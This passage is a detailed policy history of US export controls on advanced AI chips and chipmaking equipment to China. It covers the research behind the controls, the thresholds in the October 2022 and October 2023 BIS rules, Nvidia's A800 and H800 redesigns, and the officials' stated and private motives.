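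A control on advanced chips would work by making computation more expensive. A developer with only older chips could still perform the same computation, but a job that cost an American company $10 million would cost that developer at least $100 million. The developer would have to pay at least ten times as much for every experiment, including the failures.

Khan and a colleague, Carrick Flynn, then counted the companies that in 2019 had or planned to build the capacity to make chips at each transistor size or smaller, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020).

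| Transistor size | First mass production | Chipmakers worldwide | Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 16 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 8 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 1 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 0 |

As factories became more expensive, fewer chipmakers could sell enough chips to cover the cost, until only three remained. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were already making 5 nm chips, and Intel of the United States hoped to do so within several years.

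Even fewer companies made the essential chipmaking machines. American, Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 90 percent of the equipment market, and Chinese companies had about 2 percent. Only ASML and Nikon sold lithography machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nm or below, and only ASML sold EUV machines. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020) noted that one manufacturer made only a few dozen of its lithography machines a year, at $116 million each, and had a long waiting list. Officials can track a few dozen machines, and the machines' size makes them hard to smuggle. A buyer who did smuggle one would still need parts and repairs.

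Flynn compared general-purpose AI software to a machine shop, in which engineers make specialised tools. American companies gave such software away on purpose, because outside developers improved it for free and new employees arrived already knowing how to use it. An export control would have to stop people from copying software that its owners wanted to share. The underlying algorithms were often decades old and described in published papers. Flynn thought existing rules covered the datasets with clear military uses, and expected controls on most other datasets to fail.

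The Trump administration had begun with controls on software. In January 2020, it started requiring a licence to export certain AI software for satellite imagery (Bown, 2020). Flynn accepted controls on software for a single sensitive task but objected to wider controls on the general tools of AI research.

People can also take their knowledge across a border without an export licence. Khan and Flynn reported that perhaps a thousand engineers recruited from Taiwan's chip industry had helped SMIC reach 14 nm. But Khan and Flynn did not expect Chinese factories to get beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future, because the Dutch were blocking exports of EUV machines to China. They also saw skilled labour as a constraint on China, since building a full set of chipmaking machines would require engineers with rare experience.

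### Talent as a reason to control hardware

CSET's researchers favored hardware controls partly to protect the American talent supply, and did not regard them as a substitute for attracting talent. In a January 2019 letter to the Commerce Department, CSET's director, Jason Matheny, warned that controls on AI software could restrict who worked on AI in the United States and what Americans discussed with foreign colleagues. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. Matheny (2019) expected that such rules would lead fewer top researchers to come and many to leave, which would benefit companies in rival countries. Flynn repeated the argument a year later. A ban on selling lithography machines to China, by contrast, would have little effect on what an AI researcher in California could publish.

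CSET's report on the American AI workforce also recommended immigration reform to attract and keep foreign researchers. According to CSET's summary, its advice to the next administration combined targeted export controls with support for a research community that draws talent from around the world. The supply-chain papers were about which technologies to restrict, a choice that did not require deciding whether an extra chip or an extra researcher would do more for American AI.

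In March 2021 a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, ranked the government's means of influencing AI for national security by how likely it was to use them, not by their merit. Khan and his co-authors put federal research spending first, followed by restrictions on foreign investment, export controls, stricter vetting of visa applicants and wider visa pathways. They thought the government was more likely to restrict exports than to admit more researchers.

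### Machines before chips

The same researchers mostly opposed broad controls on AI chips, at least until controls on equipment were in place. Matheny told the Commerce Department that chips were not yet a desirable target, because Chinese companies would respond by making their own. Both Matheny and Flynn cited the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer whose builders used a Chinese processor design after US export controls kept Intel from supplying its Xeon processors. Less than a year and a half after the controls, the TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, a title it held for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese chip industry gained that revenue as well as experience.

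The case shows the risk of controlling chips alone, though Flynn noted that the Chinese processors may have been made with imported equipment. If so, stricter equipment controls might have prevented the substitution. Khan and Flynn therefore proposed a presumption of denial for lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nm or below, and for other chipmaking equipment that the United States and its allies dominated. They estimated that China's share of world chip capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent as its existing machines wore out. Weighted toward advanced chips, its share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent.

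Meanwhile, American and allied companies would keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes. Chinese buyers would then have less reason to pay for an expensive domestic industry, and the United States could still refuse sales to the military or to surveillance agencies. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* set out the same aim of keeping China dependent on imported advanced chips. The NSCAI likewise proposed strict limits on chipmaking machines and mild ones on chips. The October 2022 controls went further and restricted both.

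Waiting to restrict chip sales was risky because a civilian buyer in China might pass chips, or models trained on them, to the armed forces. China's dependence on these chips would be useful only if the allies could tell harmful uses from harmless ones, or were prepared to cut off supply later. The argument that compute was the main driver of AI made the delay harder to defend, because every year of sales would help Chinese developers train larger models.

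In 2021, Daniels and Chang thought a nation's ability to use large amounts of compute could become a new element of its power, alongside data, talent and organisations adapted to AI. But they also observed that compute "can flow more easily than many traded goods", which limits the value of counting hardware. A developer in Shanghai can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without any chip entering China. The supply-chain papers covered who could manufacture chips much better than who would use them.

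### A conviction without proof

Buchanan and Khan both joined the Biden administration in 2021. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalled arriving at the White House with hypotheses about compute and national security that he "believed were sound but couldn't prove to anyone". He said a small group of colleagues agreed, and that the scaling laws had put "real math" behind an intuition few people held. GPT-3 then added evidence that large investments would produce more capable systems.

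Buchanan took part in these events and gave this account several years later, when he thought he had been proved right. The written record supports much of it. He had published the argument in 2020, when the evidence was as incomplete as he says. Researchers had measured a scaling law for text prediction and built one striking model, but no one had demonstrated a link to military power. He remembers his position on export controls as "always maximalist", but his 2020 article asked policymakers to consider restrictions and warned that these might help China's chip industry.

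## What the October 2022 export controls restricted, and how

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he, Khan and a few colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 getting export controls on computing power through the government. BIS released the controls on October 7, 2022, and justified them mainly by citing China's military modernization. The rule restricts AI without defining it. When a member of the public asked which parameters of AI the officials had considered, Kendler replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI.

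Some parts of the rule apply to a product sent anywhere in China, while others depend on how the buyer will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated how many extra licence applications each part would bring.

| Part of the rule | What needed a licence | Limit | Extra applications a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chips above the limit, and computers containing them | Speed score of 4,800 and links of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) | 1,600 |
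| Supercomputers | Chips and computer parts that the seller knows are for a supercomputer in China | 100 petaflops at 64 bits within 41,600 cubic feet | 5 |
| Chipmaking machines | Certain machines that deposit thin layers of material on a chip | Eleven technical descriptions | 50 |
| Chip factories | Goods that the seller knows are for an advanced factory in China, or for making chipmaking machines there | Logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, NAND with 128 layers or more | 25 |
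| Help from "U.S. persons" | Support for the same kinds of factory | As for factories | 5 |

Chips account for almost all of the expected paperwork, but the other controls could still matter, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply for a license.

### The test for chips

A chip fell under entry 3A090 of the control list if it met two conditions at once:

- **Speed:** its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
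- **Links:** it could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory chips, at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions.

BIS multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles because a chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, but excluded speeds a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

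The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100. The datasheet from NVIDIA gives its 16-bit speed as 312 trillion operations per second, or 624 trillion with the zero-skipping shortcut. BIS counted the lower figure:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's links run at 600 GB/s, exactly the link limit, and the chip exceeded the speed limit by 4 percent, so exporters needed a licence to send it to China. The close fit suggests that officials set the limits with the A100 in mind, although BIS did not say so. Nvidia had already said that the letters BIS sent before the rule covered the A100, among other chips.

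Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links are slow, fast processors sit idle. BIS required both conditions, so the controls did not cover chips that were fast but poorly suited to large clusters. Kendler described the measures as applying only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers that existed at the time.

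An exporter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt civilian computers that contained only one restricted chip. BIS (2023) refused because buyers could then have evaded the chip control by importing the chips inside other equipment.

### The A800 and H800

The test covered a chip only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the links. By November 8, 2022, about a month after the rule came out, Euronews (2022) had published a Reuters report on a new Nvidia chip for China, the A800. Its processing speed matched the A100's, but its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. At least two major Chinese server makers already offered the A800 on their websites, and one was selling it in a product it had previously advertised with the A100.

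| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed score (limit 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Link speed (limit 600 GB/s) | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Licence needed under entry 3A090 in 2022 | Yes | No |

Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the restricted link speed, so the A800 would have needed a licence if a customer could have restored that speed with a software update.

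Nvidia later altered the H100 in a similar way and sold it in China as the H800. According to Fortune (2023), the controls had put hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's revenue at risk. Selling the altered chips was legal because BIS had published an exact limit and the chips were below it.

A simple calculation shows why the slower links were a mild handicap. Moving the same data at 400 GB/s takes 1.5 times as long as at 600 GB/s. If chips spend a fraction *f* of a training run waiting for data from one another, the run on A800s takes

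1 + 0.5*f*

times as long as on A100s. With *f* at 20 percent, a 30-day run becomes a 33-day run. Engineers can reduce the loss by arranging for chips to compute while they exchange data. A buyer could also add 10 percent more chips, although that creates more traffic between them.

### The supercomputer clause

BIS also restricted sales of items for use in supercomputers, regardless of which chips the machines used. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Scientists use 64-bit numbers for simulations that need high precision, such as those of nuclear explosions.

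The A100 can perform 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second with its specialised "tensor cores" and 9.7 trillion without them. The limit of 100 petaflops is 100,000 trillion, so the number of A100s in a legal "supercomputer" is

100,000 / 19.5 ≈ 5,129 with tensor cores

100,000 / 9.7 ≈ 10,310 without them

The definition's reference to "maximum theoretical" capacity favours the lower number. NVIDIA (2020) likewise rates a board of eight A100s at 156 trillion operations per second, which is 19.5 trillion for each chip, so 642 such boards reach the limit. (The 32-bit limit takes about 10,257 chips, so a growing cluster reaches the 64-bit limit first.)

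Operators could rarely avoid the rule by spreading their chips out. BIS gave the example of equipment racks 6.5 feet high covering 6,400 square feet of floor. If each rack takes up 4 by 4 feet, 400 fit side by side. Dividing 5,129 chips among them puts only about 13 in each, fewer than two Nvidia boards hold. Even if aisles took up half the floor, the remaining 200 racks would need only about 26 chips each.

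A cluster of this size could also train GPT-3 in about a week. At 16 bits, the same 5,129 chips have a combined speed of 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate assumes that the chips sustain a third of their combined speed, as OpenAI did in its estimates of training compute. BIS wrote the limit in the units of scientific computing, but a company that wanted to train only language models could exceed it.

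The clause covered much smaller machines than the "exascale supercomputers" Kendler said it applied to. Exascale usually means 1,000 petaflops, ten times the limit in the rule.

The supercomputer rule also covered chips that entry 3A090 did not restrict. A seller who knew that a shipment of A800s was going into a supercomputer in China needed a licence, but could freely sell the same chips for smaller systems. If the A800 matched the A100's 64-bit performance, a cluster of about 5,129 of them would have been large enough to count as a supercomputer under the rule.

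The clause was weak because it depended on what the seller knew. A Chinese cloud company could buy servers from several suppliers and combine them later. One commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that an operator could quietly upgrade a permitted computer until it passed the limit, and asked for a published list of known supercomputers. BIS promised to add more supercomputers to the Entity List. It did not expect sellers to obtain a statement from every computer user in China, but they had to assess the information that reached them in the normal course of business. BIS also confirmed that computers connected over long distances through the internet did not count as one supercomputer.

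### Chip factories and their machines

If BIS had restricted only finished chips, Chinese companies could have imported machines and made their own. The rule therefore covered factories in China that produced any of three kinds of chip:

- **Logic chips**, which process data, at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat.
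- **DRAM**, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm or below. This figure is the "half-pitch", half the distance between repeated features on the chip.
- **NAND**, the memory used for long-term storage, with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

Sellers needed a licence to supply anything under American export jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a factory they knew made such chips. A company asked whether this included items such as clean-room ventilation, pumps and boilers. BIS replied that it took "an expansive view" of which items count as used in production.

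Sellers needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology even if they did not know what a factory made, so they could not avoid the control by failing to ask. Kendler added that companies should be suspicious when a customer claimed to need a machine designed for advanced chips to make older ones.

The rule also created entry 3B090, which required a licence to send certain machines anywhere in China. All eleven descriptions in the entry concern deposition, the process of laying down very thin films. One covers machines that plate chips with cobalt, and another covers machines that fill tiny holes with metal, leaving no gap wider than 3 nm. Kendler said that only the United States produced these tools, so a Chinese factory could not order them from another country.

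BIS left lithography machines out of the new entry, although the NSCAI and CSET's researchers had prioritized them. The rule also restricted exports of parts for building chipmaking equipment in China, which made it harder for Chinese manufacturers to develop substitutes for any of these tools.

### Foreign-made goods and the 28 organisations

The October 2022 controls applied the foreign direct product rule in three ways. BIS could now control foreign-made advanced chips going to China, foreign-made components going into Chinese supercomputers, and a wider range of foreign-made goods when one of 28 listed organisations was involved in the sale.

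The 28 organisations include seven national supercomputing centres, four universities and six companies known for surveillance or speech technology, such as SenseTime and iFlytek. Most of the others design chips or build computers. All 28 were already on the Entity List, but the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that foreign factories made many supercomputer parts based on American technology, so ordinary export controls would not keep those parts from these buyers. For five of the companies, officials still reviewed licence applications for some items case by case, including items needed to detect or treat infectious disease.

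The controls also restricted Chinese chip designers. If a company in Shanghai used American software to design an AI chip above the 3A090 limits, sending the production technology out of China to a factory in Taiwan now required an American licence. Without licences, Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced AI chips or have foreign factories make them, and they would struggle to equip their own factories.

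BIS was more lenient about foreign engineers working in the United States. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS exempted deemed exports from the new China licence requirement, so the requirement did not itself stop a Chinese engineer in California from working on an advanced chip. A drafting mistake did restrict deemed exports of some computer technology until BIS corrected it in 2023. The exemption avoided much of the harm to American talent that Matheny had feared from controls on AI software.

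### Which licences BIS would grant

Officials reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. They made one large exception, for supplies to chip factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries. They reviewed these applications case by case, considering the level of technology, the factory's customers and its plans for complying with the rule. The exception covered only chipmaking items, so an allied company could not use it to import A100s into China.

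Several smaller provisions limited the disruption. Companies could keep repairing advanced chips and computers they had legally exported, unless these were for a supercomputer or an advanced factory. Until April 7, 2023, companies based outside China and certain other countries could keep sending advanced chips to China for assembly and testing, provided that the final customers were elsewhere.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the restrictions on chipmaking equipment applied immediately, while those on chips and supercomputers took effect on October 21. BIS later defended the short notice by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

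### The October 2023 revision

On October 17, 2023, BIS replaced the chip test. It had learned that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the agency had removed link speed as a condition. (In one reply to public comments, BIS wrote that it was keeping this condition, but the new entry does not contain it.)

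The new test used two quantities:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

A multiply-and-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-and-adds per second at 16 bits, so its total processing performance is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its earlier score. BIS wrote the formula after companies complained that the 2022 rule had not defined an "operation".

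For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits worked as follows.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS before export |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS before export |

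When a seller gave notice, the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence. Chips for other markets, such as gaming, were exempt below 4,800 and required only notice above that.

The A800 now needed a licence because its total processing performance was above 4,800, whatever the speed of its links. The density limit dealt with a different workaround, dividing a chip into smaller ones. If a designer divided a chip of 820 square millimetres, with a total processing performance of 4,992, into three equal chips, each would have an area of about 273 square millimetres and a performance of 1,664, far below 4,800. A customer who bought all three would still have the same total computing power. But each small chip would need a licence, because its density would be the same as the original chip's, about 6.1, which is above the limit of 5.92.

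Dividing the same chip into four would still technically avoid the controls, since each piece would have a performance of 1,248, below the minimum of 1,600. But the buyer would have to connect more chips and would lose more time moving data between them. A designer could instead lower the density by making the chip larger without raising its performance, but each chip would cost more. Adding silicon made with an old, cheap process would not lower the density, because BIS counted only the area made with non-planar transistors.

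Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he and his colleagues would include the density parameter if they could redo the 2022 controls. It would have prevented some later workarounds. Exempting chips based on link speed alone was a more serious mistake than omitting density, because Nvidia could still have sold the A800 if BIS had added a density limit but continued to restrict only chips with fast links.

The revised chip controls took effect on November 17, 2023, nearly 13 months after the original ones. In the meantime Chinese companies could legally buy A800s and H800s, and DeepSeek later trained models on H800s.

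BIS also acted against purchases through other countries. It required a licence to send restricted chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so that a Chinese company could not buy them through a foreign subsidiary. It extended the presumption of denial to Macau and all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Exports to other countries that it considered possible transit routes also needed licences, with a presumption of approval. BIS was also concerned about Chinese companies renting computing power over the internet, but in 2023 it only asked for comments on how to regulate this.

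### High-bandwidth memory

Buchanan also regretted that controls on high-bandwidth memory came only a couple of years later. This memory consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to the processor, which needs a constant supply of data to run at full speed. The 80-gigabyte A100 with the fastest memory can move 2,039 GB/s to and from that memory, more than three times the speed of its links to other processors.

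In 2022 BIS explicitly excluded memory from the link test. BIS's limits on DRAM applied to factories in China, which made it harder for Chinese companies to produce advanced memory but did not generally stop them from importing it. A Chinese company that designed its own AI processor could therefore still buy memory, one of the most important components, from abroad.

### Machines from allied countries

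BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips but not to chipmaking equipment as a whole, so the United States still needed Dutch and Japanese help to restrict lithography machines. Buchanan said the more aggressive option would have been to use the rule to impose essentially a blanket ban on such equipment for China, "rather than negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese".

A blanket ban would have taken effect sooner, leaving Chinese factories less time to buy machines. But it would have imposed an American decision on companies in allied countries whose cooperation Washington needed. One commenter told BIS the United States would struggle to keep a large lead if it alienated its allies, and others warned that foreign manufacturers would remove American parts and software from their products to escape US jurisdiction. Kendler said BIS would seek the same controls from other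 countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on military and dual-use goods.

The controls also depended on telling advanced factories from older ones, but some machines, such as the better argon fluoride immersion machines, can be used in both. BIS warned sellers to investigate when a factory making older chips planned to move to more advanced ones. ChinaTalk's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, cited cases where BIS had listed one factory but not another across the street.

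Schneider also said that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls. This is evidence that Chinese chipmakers could still buy a great deal, but the total includes machines for making older chips, which BIS had deliberately left unrestricted, and it does not show how many machines were used to make advanced chips. In October 2023, BIS added more types of equipment to the controls and extended the licence requirements to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo.

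## The stated reasons for the October 2022 controls and the reasons their authors held

BIS justified the October 2022 controls by describing what China's armed forces and police could do with fast computers. Several officials who had pushed for the controls also had a separate reason to support them, because they believed that computing power would decide which country built the most capable AI.

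### The military case

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China's military was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and intercepting signals. It said weapons designers were using them to model nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the authorities were using AI tools to track citizens. BIS also cited an April 2021 assessment in which US intelligence agencies expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

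For the nuclear work BIS could name particular machines and laboratories. It described the military uses of AI only in general terms.

BIS also had to explain why a ban aimed at the military should cover civilian buyers. It cited military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its armed forces and civilian research and industry. Older controls on Americans who helped foreign weapons programmes generally applied only to those who knew what their work was for. BIS argued that China's policy made this harder to find out, so the new controls applied even when a supplier could not determine the final use.

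Military-civil fusion is a reason to distrust Chinese civilian buyers, but it does not explain why officials picked these chips. Those buyers could also pass trucks or ordinary laptops to the army, so officials had to judge separately which goods mattered most.

At the BIS briefing in October 2022, Kendler chose China's work on advanced AI as the clearest illustration of the government's concerns and quoted the NSCAI's description of AI as "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology". She also added disinformation to the list of harms. The commission had wanted only buyers' certificates and sales reports for AI chips, so BIS was citing the commission's view of AI's importance to support a much stricter policy. Kendler said the controls were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence". This made them easier to apply, because a seller can look up a chip's speed but cannot easily check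 what the buyer will compute.

### From named supercomputers to a general rule

BIS cited three earlier rounds of additions to the Entity List as precedents. In February 2015, it had listed China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres over suspected nuclear weapons work. The university had used American processors and circuit boards to build the centres' supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2.

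In June 2019 BIS added five organizations to the Entity List that were working on exascale computing and had ties to the military. In April 2021 it added seven more for buying American goods to support military modernization, including the chip designer Phytium. By then it was restricting both the laboratories that ran Chinese supercomputers and the companies that designed their processors.

A list of names does not cover a new laboratory that builds the same machine. The supercomputer clause of October 2022 addressed this weakness by covering any machine in China above a set size and speed, whoever owned it. The clause was a fairly natural extension of a policy that BIS had followed for seven years.

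These three rounds account for only 16 of the 28 organisations whose terms BIS tightened in 2022. The other 12 include the six surveillance and speech companies, and surveillance explains their presence better than nuclear simulation does. None of the three rounds restricted a type of chip for every buyer in China, so the chip clause departed further from precedent than the supercomputer clause did.

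### Sullivan's speech of September 16, 2022

Three weeks before BIS released the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for export controls. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group founded by Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI. According to the White House text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), the government had previously used a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

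Only 18 months earlier, the NSCAI had recommended staying at least two generations ahead in microelectronics. A fixed limit on chip performance eventually leaves China further behind than a constant two-generation lead would. If each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before, a two-generation lead means Chinese buyers can always get chips a quarter as fast as the best. Under a fixed limit, their chips are an eighth as fast after three generations and a sixteenth after four. BIS chose a fixed limit in 2022 and still used the same score as the main limit in its 2023 revision.

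Sullivan also saw a more aggressive use for export controls, which he said could impose costs on adversaries and over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". He based this on the example of Russia, which he said had been forced to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment after the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to it earlier that year.

Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer, called the speech a "transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes the previous policy as blocking exports that were likely to have military uses or that would make it harder for America to keep its advantage in commercial technologies with possible military applications.

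Kendler repeated Sullivan's phrase at the briefing and said the new measures were meant to achieve this larger lead. The official case was therefore already broader than the rule's list of weapons, since a government can want the largest possible lead in a technology without knowing which military uses will matter.

Sullivan's speech kept talent as a priority. He described four pillars of technology strategy, in this order: investment in science and industry, STEM talent, protection of American technology, and alliances. He called attracting foreign talent "truly America's superpower". Three weeks later the government issued a sweeping new rule under the third pillar, which it could do without Congress.

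### The CHIPS Act was a different policy

Sullivan put the CHIPS and Science Act, with its $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, under the investment pillar. In his interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan treated the act and the export controls as separate policies, although they came out within two months of each other and some of the same officials worked on both. He called the act "a supply chain policy" that people could support without believing in AGI, or even in very powerful AI.

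The CHIPS Act and the export controls also addressed different problems. The Act was meant to get advanced chips made in the United States, but even if it had fully succeeded, Chinese companies could still have bought them. The controls were meant to keep the best chips from China, and would have left the United States dependent on Taiwan even if they had worked perfectly.

The act also funded chips that had little to do with AI. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, said at an online Brookings event that it covered memory and older "legacy" chips because of their role in the wider economy (*Global China*, 2022, transcript). The two policies did overlap in the act's "guardrails", which limited what subsidised companies could invest in Chinese chip factories.

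### What the authors believed about computing power

Buchanan named Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins as the other members of his and Khan's small group. He recalled that Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the government's attention. They still had to persuade other departments. In one meeting, someone addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice.

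Buchanan also said that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that the public justification, which included nuclear weapons, was "completely true". A person can want a policy mainly because of a belief about AI and still honestly defend it with a second reason that more people accept. His account leaves open whether the government would have adopted the same rule if nobody in the group had believed in scaling.

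Buchanan disclosed in the interview that he advised Anthropic and other AI companies, and Chhabra has since become Anthropic's head of national security policy. Both therefore have some interest in showing that the controls were wise, although Buchanan made the main argument publicly in 2020.

The best evidence from the time is Chhabra's answer at the Brookings event on September 30, 2022, a week before the rule and two months before ChatGPT. Asked about the letters that had stopped Nvidia's sales, he said the administration was concerned that some countries might use such chips for modelling, large language models and "obviously, weapons development as well". BIS did not mention language models in the background section of the rule, but at least one of the officials behind it clearly had them in mind.

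Chhabra also said the administration looked for technologies to restrict that would take a rival years of engineering to reproduce, since a ban on something China could copy quickly would achieve nothing. It wanted to avoid restrictions that would let companies in other countries take over American companies' sales. Buchanan's 2020 case for restricting chips and chipmaking machines used much the same reasoning.

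Sullivan has described his thinking in slightly different ways. In a March 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he said that even before ChatGPT "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything", and that this lay behind the phrase about the largest possible lead. In August 2025, he told The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast, that the original aim was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input to its national security. He said language models later "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard", meaning the small set of technologies the government restricted. The two accounts can both be true if officials already believed in 2022 that compute was important but were less sure what systems it would produce.

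The officials behind the controls had at least discussed very powerful AI. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that Sullivan organised a Situation Room exercise in 2022 on an AI arms race with China, whose scenarios possibly included the arrival of AGI. The reference to AGI is the reporter's wording, and the details are classified, so this is thin evidence about the reasons for the rule.

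Alan Estevez, who ran BIS in 2022, treated the two reasons as one. When The Wire China asked him why the controls had been necessary, in *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he answered that AI would drive the future of military operations. On this view, a restriction on AI is a military measure, and the only question is how much it also affects civilian AI.

### What the two clauses measure

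The technical limits are useful evidence of officials' purpose because officials had to choose them. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean less precision. In the common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049. Physicists simulate an explosion as millions of small changes, which this kind of rounding could erase, so they usually use 64-bit numbers. Training an AI model tolerates rounding much better, so developers do most of the multiplication with shorter numbers, which is faster, and keep some running totals at higher precision.

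The supercomputer clause's 64-bit limit therefore suits a rule about weapons simulation. The chip clause's speed score could in principle catch a chip for either kind of work, and Nvidia's A100 shows which kind it actually caught. The chip's 16-bit score of 4,992 was just over the limit of 4,800, but at 64 bits it scored only about a quarter of the limit:

19.5 × 64 = 1,248

The A100 needed a licence only because of its speed on shorter numbers. To reach the 4,800 threshold on 64-bit operations alone, a chip would have had to perform 75 trillion of them per second, nearly four times as many as the A100. That would have been an odd threshold to choose if BIS had cared only about nuclear simulation.

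The condition on link speed also points toward AI training, though less clearly, since large simulations also need chips that exchange data quickly. It makes it unlikely that officials were only targeting devices such as drones or radar sets that run finished AI models, because these may need only one chip or a few and would gain little from very fast links. Officials who made fast links a condition were thinking about large clusters, and together with the emphasis on short numbers, this suggests that they wanted to limit the training of large models.

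None of this shows whether officials were worried about military models or about AI in general, since an army training a model to analyse satellite images would want the same chips as a company training a chatbot. A further clue is that the chip clause required a licence for sales to any buyer in China. BIS expected chips to account for nearly all the additional licence applications, and officials knew that the clause would mostly affect ordinary trade.

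### Three readings of the rule

AI was part of the reasoning behind the controls from the beginning. Chhabra had named language models before the rule came out, and outside experts saw the connection within days. The think tank CSIS published its analysis that same October under the title *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. This evidence counts against the reading that the United States adopted a military rule in 2022 and turned it into an AI policy after ChatGPT, although the nuclear precedents and Sullivan's remark about language models support that reading. Later events may have changed how far officials wanted to take the controls.

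The rule can also be read as an AI policy written in military language, which fits Buchanan's account and the design of the chip clause. The military language is weak evidence about motives, because BIS issues export controls on grounds of national security and foreign policy and would have written about weapons whatever its officials privately cared about most. But "disguise" would be too strong a word, because BIS wrote openly that it intended to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses contrary to American interests, and Kendler put AI at the centre of her defence of the rule. The supercomputer clause would also be hard to explain if the military case were only a cover.

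Other evidence suggests continuity with the first Trump administration. Sullivan told The Wire China that the Trump administration had "pioneered this kind of choke point technology restriction" by keeping ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, the policy under which the chipmaker SMIC had lost its order. Congress had barred federal purchases from the telecommunications company Huawei in the defence authorisation act for 2019 (Phenomenal World, 2025), and BIS had used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories. In October 2022 BIS added a new category to the Entity List provision it had written for Huawei and placed the 28 organisations in that category.

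Most of the legal tools were old, but they had been used against particular companies, Huawei and SMIC. The chip clause covered a whole country and set its limit by a measure of computing power. Officials could write such a rule quickly because the tools already existed, but that doesn't explain why they chose the A100, a chip that a Chinese internet company could have bought freely a few months earlier.

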